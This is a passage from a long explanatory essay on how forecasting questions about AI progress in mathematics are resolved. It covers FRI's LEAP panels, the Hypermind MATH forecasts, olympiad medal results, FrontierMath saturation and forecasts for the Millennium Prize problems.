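With an expert council, several people judge whether a milestone has been met. In the Millennium question, a solution counts if AI finds it, or if the people who find it testify that AI helped substantially. FRI will then ask five mathematicians in the relevant field whether the AI-assisted part is original, important and probably impossible without the AI, and at least three must say yes. A mathematician who thinks the AI's contribution was important, but that people could have managed without it, should say no. If each of the five judges is right 80% of the time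 and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because the judges read the same proof and testimony.

Councils can also judge hypothetical cases, such as whether a lab could have built a system if it had tried. They are less useful where experts have no better evidence than anyone else. The 2023 list includes a question about how much extinction risk comes from AI training runs of various sizes. Its compilers doubted that it made sense for a council to settle this question, because the council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters.

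When no outside fact will settle a question, organisers can ask a panel to vote and treat the result as the answer, which is called intersubjective resolution. FRI uses it for the AGI question and for the 2030 scenarios. The voters in 2030 will be able to see what AI can do by then, but many will also have forecast the result, and some may favour the scenario they predicted. With hundreds of voters, no single member can do much to change the outcome. FRI chose not to resolve its question about AI's overall impact by 2040, because it considers the question inherently subjective. Instead, it offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations.

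A related method avoids the wait by scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, which serve as a proxy for the truth. According to *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), the score measures accuracy only if the proxy is unbiased. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance but expects the others to say 35%. If the penalty is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecaster's report and *y* is the others' answer, the forecaster does best by reporting 35%, so the score rewards agreement with the group's bias.

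The evidence for these methods is encouraging but limited. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people took part in ten forecasting tasks. Some had no accuracy incentive, some earned rewards for matching the real outcomes, and some for matching superforecasters' forecasts. The last group was significantly more accurate than people without an incentive and only slightly less accurate than those scored on real outcomes, and the latter difference could be due to chance. However, participants in the last group may simply have tried to predict the truth, assuming superforecasters would be close to it. They might behave differently if they expected the forecasters they had to match to be wrong.

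FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also had people predict each other's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among the experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the better predictors understood the opposing arguments better. That would be a reason to trust their lower estimates, but people with common views may simply find it easier to guess other people's forecasts.

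### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

FRI's use of a panel vote led to a public dispute soon after it released its first LEAP report in November 2025. FRI reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the "rapid" scenario by 2030, and a 28% chance for the "slow" one. But it had asked the experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, so it had presented predicted vote shares as probabilities.

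Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, someone who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will vote "slow" and someone who is only 51% sure should both answer 30%. Bouchard also objected that the early summaries left out the words "best matching". AI progress could be closer to the rapid scenario than to the other two without including everything in it. FRI quickly accepted the second point but at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, since it was using the panel's collective judgement to settle the question.

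Another forum writer, titotal, then continued the argument with an example of how far apart the numbers could be. In the example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If progress is rapid, the expert thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of getting the most votes and expects it to get about 85% of the votes. If progress isn't rapid, the expert gives "rapid" a 20% chance of getting the most votes and expects it to get about 20% of them.

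| What the expert estimates | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that progress will be rapid | The expert's own belief | 23% |
| Probability that "rapid" will get the most votes | 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 | 36% |
| Expected share of votes for "rapid" | 0.23 × 0.85 + 0.77 × 0.20 | 35% |

FRI asked for the share of votes, described it in a footnote as the probability that panelists would choose the scenario, and reported it in the main text as the probability of rapid progress. The expert's best answer also depends on the scoring rule. FRI penalises the squared error, so the expert should give the average of the possible shares, 35%. If it penalised the absolute error, the best answer would be the median, 20%.

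It is unclear which of these quantities respondents had in mind. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what they had to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said that he had misread it. titotal argued that others had probably done the same, since the report itself confused the different versions, and that nobody can now be sure what the 23% means. If everyone did answer the question as FRI wrote it, the figure can be read as the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". That equals the chance of rapid progress only if the panel can be expected to vote for "rapid" exactly as often as progress is rapid.

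FRI's researchers defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so FRI can't score a direct forecast of the scenario, but it can score a forecast of the vote. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also imagined an expert called Bob who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's prediction of what his peers will say is still useful, and researchers can reward him if it is accurate. titotal replied that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random.

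FRI corrected the report within about a month. *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the results, now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report, since each of its five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report was still valid, but thought the error mattered because this was one of the few questions about AI progress as a whole and people were likely to quote the answer alone.

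titotal suggested asking people directly for the probability of each scenario, and then asking how likely each is to win the vote or how many panelists will recognise the right one. FRI could score the later answers in 2030, and the first would show what people believe about AI. A later survey moved part of the way towards this. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reused the three scenarios but reported probabilities of which one an expert panel would judge the best match. On average, economists gave 14% to rapid progress, 47% to moderate and 39% to slow. These are still forecasts of a panel's judgement, so an economist who distrusts the panel might give different probabilities for AI progress itself.

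Bouchard objected mainly to the scenarios. In the "slow" scenario, household robots can make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030, although they are slower than most people, need a consistent environment and sometimes need human guidance. In the same scenario, AI does about half of all freelance software jobs that would take a person a day. Bouchard put the chance of AI having all the scenario's abilities by 2030 at well under one in 1,000. Calling this scenario "slow" and offering nothing slower could lead respondents to treat contested abilities as the minimum to expect.

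In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard cited several forecasts as evidence. The Metaculus median for a reliable and general household robot was mid-2032. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, expected a general-purpose humanoid for household chores to take about another decade. Experts surveyed in 2020 and 2021 thought machines could, within ten years, automate 47% of the time people spend washing dishes. These forecasts show that people disagreed about home robots, but they don't show that the slow scenario was too optimistic. A robot that sometimes needs help in a few suitable homes is much easier to build than a reliable and general one, and could arrive years earlier.

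FRI's researchers replied that "best matching" also covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario. They had tried a version that described current abilities but cut the description to keep the survey short. So a vote for "slow" doesn't imply any particular ability. Someone who expects home robots to make no progress by 2030 and someone who expects them to load dishwashers in a few homes could both choose it. The original report also described the slow scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", which is hard to reconcile with the household robots it includes. Neither the 28% nor the economists' 39% is therefore a forecast that robots will be able to load dishwashers.

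## Mathematics benchmarks and olympiad medals

Forecasting questions about AI in mathematics depend less on a panel's judgement than those about household robots, because the people who set a mathematics problem usually know the answer. Many forecasts concern the tests in this table.

| Test | Problems | What the AI submits | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,500 problems from American school competitions | A final answer | A program compares it with the answer key |
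| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Six new problems a year | Complete proofs | Mathematicians give up to seven points each |
| FrontierMath | 338 problems, nearly all unpublished | A final answer | A program checks it |

A program can easily mark thousands of final answers, but it gives full credit for a right answer reached by a bad argument. Exposing bad arguments means marking full proofs, which somebody has to read.

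### MATH and the Hypermind forecasts

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, released the MATH dataset in 2021. Each problem has one short answer, such as a number or a formula. On a subset of the problems, a computer science doctoral student who disliked mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time IMO gold medallist scored 90%. The best AI model at the time scored 6.9% on the dataset. At least one person told the group that the dataset was pointless because it was far beyond what models could do.

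In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the group, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. Forecasters had until the end of September to predict the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, with more of the money going to the later dates. Forecasters gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check whether they had at least considered the actual result possible.

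The forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022. They expected the score to pass 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, far into the upper tail of their distribution. It came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text. Google released the result on 30 June, the last day that counted. Had Google waited one more day, the best score would have been about 7% and the forecast would have been too high. When progress comes in jumps like this, a score on a single date is a noisy test of forecasting skill.

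The forecasters still had reasons to allow for a jump in scores. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, so the early results were weak evidence of what a serious attempt could achieve. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score had also risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

Hypermind's website may have made forecasters more overconfident by limiting how widely they could spread their probability. A forecast centered on 12.7% would have needed a standard deviation of about 19 points to put the actual result, 50.3%, only two standard deviations away. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said he would have put more weight on high scores if the site had let him combine several distributions, as Metaculus does, but he thought there was a 90% chance that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had paid a forecasting group called Samotsvety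 about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, using software without this limit. The June 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of its 2026 forecast. The limit can therefore explain some of the overconfidence, but forecasters would probably have expected slow progress without it.

The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The score was about 68% against a forecast of 57%, far in the tail of the forecast distribution. Models improved somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in videos, but more slowly than expected at classifying images that someone had altered to fool them.

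On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecast distributions for the MATH and MMLU scores as of 30 June 2023. The MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had expected slightly more progress than there was. The MMLU score fell at his 66th percentile. Metaculus users made similar forecasts. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information and did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution.

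Steinhardt listed ways models might improve at MATH and estimated how many points each would add. Most of these improvements happened, although he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. This is some evidence that his method was sound, but two results near the middle of a distribution don't prove much, because a forecaster whose distributions are far too wide will also get results like these.

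The 2023 score also depended on the rules about outside help. OpenAI researchers reached 69.6% with a version of GPT-4. Their best method scored about ten points higher but didn't count, because it used training data that the question excluded. That August, other researchers reported 84.3% from GPT-4 with a tool for running code. MATH's rules excluded calculators because some of the contests have whole-number answers below 1,000, so a short program can often try them all.

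### Wording a question about an olympiad medal

MATH's problems and answers are public, so a model may have seen them in training. The IMO's organisers write new problems every year. Contestants, who must be under 20, get four and a half hours for three problems on each of two days and can score up to 42 points. They have to give a rigorous proof without logical errors or missing conditions, so a correct final answer isn't enough (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

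The answer to "Will an AI win an IMO gold medal?" can depend on details that the medal table doesn't cover. The IMO Grand Challenge, which a group of AI researchers proposed in 2019, was an early attempt to settle such details. The AI would receive the problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and have to answer in Lean as well.

Checking proofs in Lean removes arguments about marking, because the program either accepts a proof or rejects it. But someone must first translate the problems into Lean, and a careless translation could give away part of the solution. Lean also tests a different skill, since a system could be excellent at it but unable to read the original exam paper, or could write proofs that satisfy any human marker but fail to produce valid Lean code. An unfinished proof gets no credit in Lean, whereas a human contestant can collect a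 few points for one.

The Grand Challenge gave the AI the same time as the contestants. A time limit restricts an AI less than a human contestant, because a company can run thousands of attempts at once and submit the best one. A question about whether AI can win a medal at a reasonable price therefore also needs a limit on computing costs.

The developers also had to release the AI publicly before the first day of the contest. Outsiders could then repeat the test, and nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems. But few companies want to give away their best model, so the answer could still be "no" long after AI had become good enough to win gold.

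Google DeepMind and OpenAI's results in 2024 and 2025 show how much these choices matter.

| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Problems in ordinary language | No, people translated them | Yes | Yes |
| Within the contest's time limit | No, up to three days for a problem | Yes | Yes |
| Official IMO marking | No, two outside mathematicians | Yes | No, three former medallists |
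| Public release before the contest | No | No | No |

The threshold for gold was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. The 2024 system missed gold by one point. Had it scored that point, there would have been an argument about whether translating the problems and computing for three days were acceptable. Both 2025 systems scored exactly 35, so losing a single point for an untidy proof would have meant silver. A forecasting question that required official marking could resolve yes on Google DeepMind's 2025 result but not on OpenAI's. None of the three systems met the Grand Challenge's condition of public release.

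### Olympiad forecasts against results

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, had forecast this milestone while debating whether AI progress would be fairly smooth, as Christiano expected, or more abrupt, as Yudkowsky did. In February 2022, Christiano recorded their probabilities that an AI would be able to win gold at one of the IMOs from 2022 to 2025. His was below 8% and Yudkowsky's was above 16%. Yudkowsky's forecast was about technical ability only, because he had objected that the Grand Challenge's release rule could lead to a "no" even if an AI was capable of winning gold.

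The gold-level results of July 2025 favoured Yudkowsky by at least two to one (0.16/0.08). If no AI had reached gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to one (0.92/0.84), since both men thought that outcome was likelier. Yudkowsky therefore stood to gain more credibility than he risked, but a factor of two on one question shouldn't change many minds about how abrupt AI progress is. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at one of these contests at about 4%. Under his rules, the hardest problem was usually the sixth. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's 2025 systems both solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth.

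FRI surveyed a larger group in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters' median date for an IMO gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which FRI published in September 2025, reports that the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025 and the domain experts had given 8.6%.

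Both forecasts score badly, but the size of the gap between them depends on the scoring rule. The Brier scores, 0.95 and 0.84, are close because both are near the worst possible score of 1. The log scores differ more, at −3.77 and −2.45, because the experts had given the outcome almost four times as much probability.

A question about when AI will reach a milestone resolves sooner if the milestone comes early, as the gold medal did, so judging forecasters by the questions that have already resolved exaggerates their pessimism. The tournament's benchmark questions don't have this problem, because they had fixed dates and would have resolved however slowly AI improved. FRI found that forecasters were too pessimistic on those questions as well.

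| Benchmark | Experts' probability for the actual result | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, on understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters' early answers on MATH suggest that some of them hadn't followed the news. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for the 2024 score was 55%, less than five points above what Minerva reached in June 2022. They raised their forecasts a lot after exchanging arguments and information with the experts. The experts' final median for 2024 was 80%. Steinhardt forecast the same score at about that time and had almost the same median, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, compared with the experts' 95%.

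Across all resolved questions, however, FRI found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. Both groups also overestimated progress in some climate technologies, so they weren't simply biased against new technology. FRI did not find that the more accurate forecasters had systematically different views on long-term risks to humanity. The experts may have done better on AI because they follow the field more closely, but there were few AI questions, and one period of fast progress would make anyone with higher forecasts look good on all of them.

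In July 2026, AI systems reached the maximum score at a top maths contest. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), each announced 100%. Chen adds that Xiaohongshu's successful model, dots-note-3.0, is the lightest in a family of three and that the company planned to release it openly later.

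Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). After the contestants had finished, the companies received the problems and had to submit solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention and that the IMO's organisers marked the work. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four other AI systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored the full 42 points. His test was unofficial, but it suggests that a perfect score no longer required a special effort by one company.

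Huawei's system was more specialised than RedNote's. A Chinese trade report, *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026), describes an agent that Huawei built for competitions, with tools for symbolic calculation and drawing geometric figures. Either result would satisfy a forecast that "an AI" would get full marks, but a forecaster who had specified a general-purpose model could count RedNote's more confidently than Huawei's.

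A perfect IMO score covers just six problems, each of which a talented teenager can solve in a few hours. The IMO can no longer show whether next year's AI is better than this year's, so forecasters need harder problems to track further progress.

### What FrontierMath measures

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models had become hard to tell apart on MATH. Its original three tiers ranged from roughly olympiad-level problems to problems like those in early doctoral research. Epoch AI later added Tier 4. The problem writers for this tier, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each turned a few weeks of research into a question with a checkable answer.

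According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model taking the test can reason at length and run short Python programs. It then submits its answer as code, which must run within 30 seconds, and gets one point if the result is correct. The model can use up to a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and must answer soon after it passes 660,000. A FrontierMath score therefore measures what a model can do within this limit, and the same model might do better with more tokens.

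Because the program doesn't check proofs, a model can get the point by calculating a few cases and guessing the general pattern. This happened in Tier 4. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, models had solved only three of its 50 problems, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models hadn't properly justified. The same score would be more impressive if every answer came with a sound argument.

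The score also depends on who runs the test. The AI Digest survey gave its forecasters 24% as the latest FrontierMath score, after OpenAI's o3 model. A few months later, FRI gave its panel a best score of 19%, as measured by Epoch AI. The best score appeared to fall because the two figures came from different tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons why OpenAI's figures were higher: better supporting software, more computing power, or a different set of problems (180 instead of 290). A question that accepts any published score could resolve years earlier than one that accepts only Epoch AI's.

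There is also a conflict of interest, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see much of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI had all 290 problems in the first three tiers and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. If its models had learned the answers, they should do much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those in the first three tiers, compared with 42% of the rest. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign of cheating, but a modest advantage would be hard to detect with such small held-out sets.

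Errors in the benchmark turned out to be a bigger problem. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be safe. After OpenAI found more errors than expected, Epoch AI used AI models to flag suspicious problems and had mathematicians check them. In June 2026 it released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark.

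An error may be a small ambiguity, or it may make the official answer wrong, in which case a model that solves the problem gets no credit. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem will score about 90%. The accuracy of FrontierMath forecasts made before June 2026 therefore also depended on the quality of the answer key, and few forecasters could have known how bad it was.

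### The FrontierMath forecasts and the 2026 scores

The median one-year forecast in the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI analysed was almost exactly right, but longer forecasts have been less accurate. LEAP's question was "What will be the highest percentage accuracy achieved by an AI model on FrontierMath", and its last date was 1 January 2031.

Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert predicted AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 50%. They count a score of at least 90% as saturation, and only 23% of the experts had a median forecast that high. People sometimes describe the result as a forecast that AI would solve the benchmark by 2030, but most of the panel didn't expect that.

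The question covers only the first three tiers, but progress on the harder Tier 4 shows how quickly models overtook these expectations. In this table, the GPT-5 Pro score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the GPT-5.4 score comes from Epoch AI's report on that model. The other scores come from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 新浪网.

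| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

Some of the jump from 38% to 83% may be due to corrections to the problems rather than better models. But the later scores leave little doubt that the models are very good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the last score as a rounded 98%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected tier.

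In September 2026, Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated. By then, AI had solved every problem in it at least once, counting all models and attempts. This is a weaker condition than one model solving every problem in a single run, though the difference was small in this case because GPT-6 Astra missed only about one problem. GPT-5 Pro, for example, solved six problems in each of two runs but eight in total, because the two sets of six weren't the same. A question about whether AI will "solve" a benchmark needs to specify which condition applies.

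GPT-6 Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, but that this solution was quite close to his own. His comparison is better evidence of mathematical ability than the point the model received, although it concerns a single problem.

Mathematicians had expected the benchmark to last longer. The Fields Medallist Terence Tao looked at some of the research-level problems before the 2024 launch and thought AI might not solve the hardest ones for several years. Epoch AI once wrote beside its sample Tier 4 problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades, but the whole tier lasted 14 months.

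A model that solves nearly all of Tier 4 can almost certainly score above 75% on a sound version of the easier tiers, so AI probably reached the level that the median expert forecast for the end of 2030 about four years early. The official LEAP result could still be lower, because FRI's rules call for tests on the April 2025 version of the problems, which contains errors that Epoch AI has since corrected. If enough of the official answers in that version are wrong, even a model that solves every problem correctly will score below 90%, and the experts who correctly predicted saturation will be scored as less accurate than those who predicted 80%. It would be fairer to use the corrected version or leave out the faulty problems.

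Epoch AI has responded to saturation by moving to unsolved problems. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on a website of Paul Erdős's questions, selecting them for interest and difficulty. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help and on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the four other systems solved none. Its near-perfect score on Tier 4 therefore didn't mean that it could routinely do research of this kind at that price. AI may be able to contribute more when people choose the problem, guide the work or spend more. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a July 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge reported finding with Claude Fable 5. They add that the cost of such results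 and the amount of human guidance are often unclear.

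## Unsolved problems and the meaning of superhuman mathematics

An unsolved problem has no answer key, so anyone who writes a forecasting question about one has to decide what will count as a proof and how much of the work the AI must do. The word "superhuman" makes this harder, because people use it for at least four achievements that AI could reach years apart: beating contestants, proving something nobody had proved, doing so without human direction, and outperforming mathematicians across the whole field, including in choosing problems and building theories.

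### Evidence for each kind of superhuman mathematics

Contests give the clearest comparison between people and AI systems, because both answer the same problems and the same markers can grade them. At the 2026 IMO, the best AI systems and the best contestants both got full marks, so showing that AI is better than every contestant would require harder problems or a comparison of time and cost.

The evidence for a new result is a correct proof and a search that finds no earlier one. The July 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem open since 1939, met this standard quickly. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports a successful check by the next morning.

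But proving a new theorem isn't enough to show superhuman ability, since doctoral students do so every year. The evidence is stronger if many good mathematicians have tried the problem and failed, and stronger still if somebody named the problem before the AI solved it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) mentions 706 significant results that OpenAI released at once in October 2026. The number is remarkable, but it doesn't give a success rate because it excludes the problems the AI failed to solve. Epoch AI's test on 68 Erdős problems does give a success rate, because a mathematician chose the problems beforehand.

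To establish that an AI worked without human direction, outsiders need a full record of what people told it, or a repeat of the run in which it gets only the problem. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows why a short description isn't enough. The prize problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, and in September 2026 the company announced that it can. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, writes that OpenAI's mathematicians had "10,000 autonomous AI agents under their direction". According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), the agents worked for 88 hours at a cost of at least $10 million, and the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts. Most people would call the agents independent if the coordinators only restarted stalled ones, but many wouldn't if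 the coordinators told the agents which approaches to drop.

People also chose the problem. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI began on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. The rumours turned out to be about the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were also using language models to work on Navier–Stokes. Such a rumour is useful because it suggests that a few days of expensive computing might succeed.

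Outperforming mathematicians across the field is the hardest of the four to test. *Benchmark Gap #4*, a Manifold question, covers part of it. It asks how long after passing certain benchmarks AI will earn joint first authorship of a mathematics paper, and also accepts an AI that gets significant credit for both the proof and "deciding what to prove". Proof alone isn't enough, because the AI is meant to do the work of a mathematician rather than a proof assistant. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, a 2026 protest against a contest in which people prompt AI to solve research problems, takes a broader view of the job, which includes explaining methods to others, training students, and keeping a field healthy after someone has proved its main conjecture.

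A question writer could reasonably leave out the training of students. A fair test of the rest might give AI systems and experienced mathematicians a year to choose and pursue their own problems in, say, ten branches of mathematics, and have specialists judge the results without knowing who produced them. The specialists could still misjudge a new theory whose uses appear only decades later. Figures on how often mathematicians use AI are easier to get but don't measure whether AI can do all of this work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Those mathematicians found AI useful but may still have chosen the problems and judged the results themselves.

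### LEAP's Millennium Prize question

The best-documented forecasts about unsolved mathematics concern the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September of that year, LEAP members estimated the probability that AI would solve one of these problems, or "substantially assist" in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040.

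A solution that people found with AI's help needs both Clay's recognition and the approval of FRI's five mathematicians. According to Reynolds in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the mathematicians judge whether the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the probability at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers. Experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter gave at least 50%, while another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 30% to 81%, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 10% and 95%.

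Many who gave high forecasts relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. These forecasters also cited olympiad medals and rising FrontierMath scores, and argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the work. Most thought that better versions of existing language models, combined with human partners and tools such as Lean, would be enough.

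Experts with low forecasts thought that olympiad problems, which talented students can solve in an afternoon with known methods, had little in common with problems that mathematicians can spend whole careers on. They expected a solution to need new concepts, and often new kinds of AI. A few said that developers train a model by rewarding it for solving problems they can grade, and that it was unclear where they would get suitable problems beyond the level of human experts. One expert quoted Clay's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems.

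The high forecasters were mostly right about the mathematics. OpenAI, rather than Hassabis's company, solved the Navier–Stokes problem about 20 months after his remark. The low forecasters had pointed out that models solved under 10% of FrontierMath's Tier 4, but a year later the best model solved nearly all of it. Their view that a solution needs new concepts is harder to assess, because a proof can be correct long before anyone understands what is new in it.

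Some low forecasters also relied on the historical rate of solutions, but the rate depends on when the clock starts. If six problems remain open and the set has produced one solution in *N* years of combined waiting, the chance of at least one more in five years is roughly

1 − e^(−6 × 5 / *N*).

| Starting point | *N* | Chance of a solution in five years |
|---|---|---|
| The prize's announcement in 2000 | about 153 | 18% |
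| A Manifold trader's estimate of total waiting time | 500 | 6% |
| An average age of 100 years for each problem | 700 | 4% |

The first *N* counts 25 years for each of the six open problems and three for Poincaré. The second comes from a comment on Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved*. With the first *N*, one solution in 25 years gives almost the same answer as the median expert's 20%, before any allowance for AI. The calculation also ignores Clay's waiting period and the chance that people would solve the problem without AI, both of which should lower a forecast on LEAP's question.

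### How one superforecaster answered

The average age of 100 years in the last row comes from Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP research, who explained his reasoning to Reynolds. He thought counting from 2000 was a mistake because the problems are much older than the prize.

Mayland first noted that "substantially assist" was subjective, even with five judges. He also found that Clay considers a problem solved only after a qualifying outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. To count by the end of 2027, a solution therefore had to be in print by the end of 2025. Mayland put the chance at 2%.

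For the later dates he was less sure what to rely on, and he didn't know whether benchmark scores were a good guide. He reminded himself of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse, so his own sense of the problems' difficulty could mislead him. His forecast depended most on how seriously he took Hassabis's remark, which might have been hype. He then imagined having been wrong in each direction and decided that he was more likely to be underestimating progress. He answered 40% for 2030, about twice the median of both the experts and the superforecasters, and 80% for 2040.

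Mayland suspected that some panel members had never seen Hassabis's remark and that others had read the question differently. The experts' reasons support the second suspicion. Those who gave high forecasts tended to count any real acceleration of the work as substantial assistance, while those who gave low forecasts counted only work that people could not have done without AI.

### Clay's waiting period

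The two-year rule limits what a consistent forecaster can say. Write *T* for the date of publication and *W* for the time until Clay recognises the solution. Since *W* is at least two years,

P(*T* + *W* ≤ *D*) ≤ P(*T* ≤ *D* − 2 years)

for any deadline *D*. The median expert's 10% for 2027 therefore implied at least a 10% chance that somebody would publish a solution within about four months of the survey. Few people can have believed that. More probably, many experts were forecasting the mathematics and didn't apply the rule, although some low forecasters cited it explicitly.

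Two years is only the minimum, and Clay took about seven years after publication to announce that the Poincaré conjecture had met its conditions. Grigori Perelman, who proved it, declined the money, partly because Clay had not included Richard Hamilton, whose earlier work he considered important. OpenAI will not seek the Navier–Stokes prize, according to Daily Baltic. Clay still treated the Poincaré conjecture as solved after Perelman refused the prize, so OpenAI's decision need not prevent a forecasting question from resolving.

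A dispute over what the problem is could take longer to settle. OpenAI's proof uses an outside force acting on the fluid. According to Scientific American, this solves the Clay problem as written, but many experts imagine the problem without the force, and some may say OpenAI used a loophole. Williams reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on 20 November 2026.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

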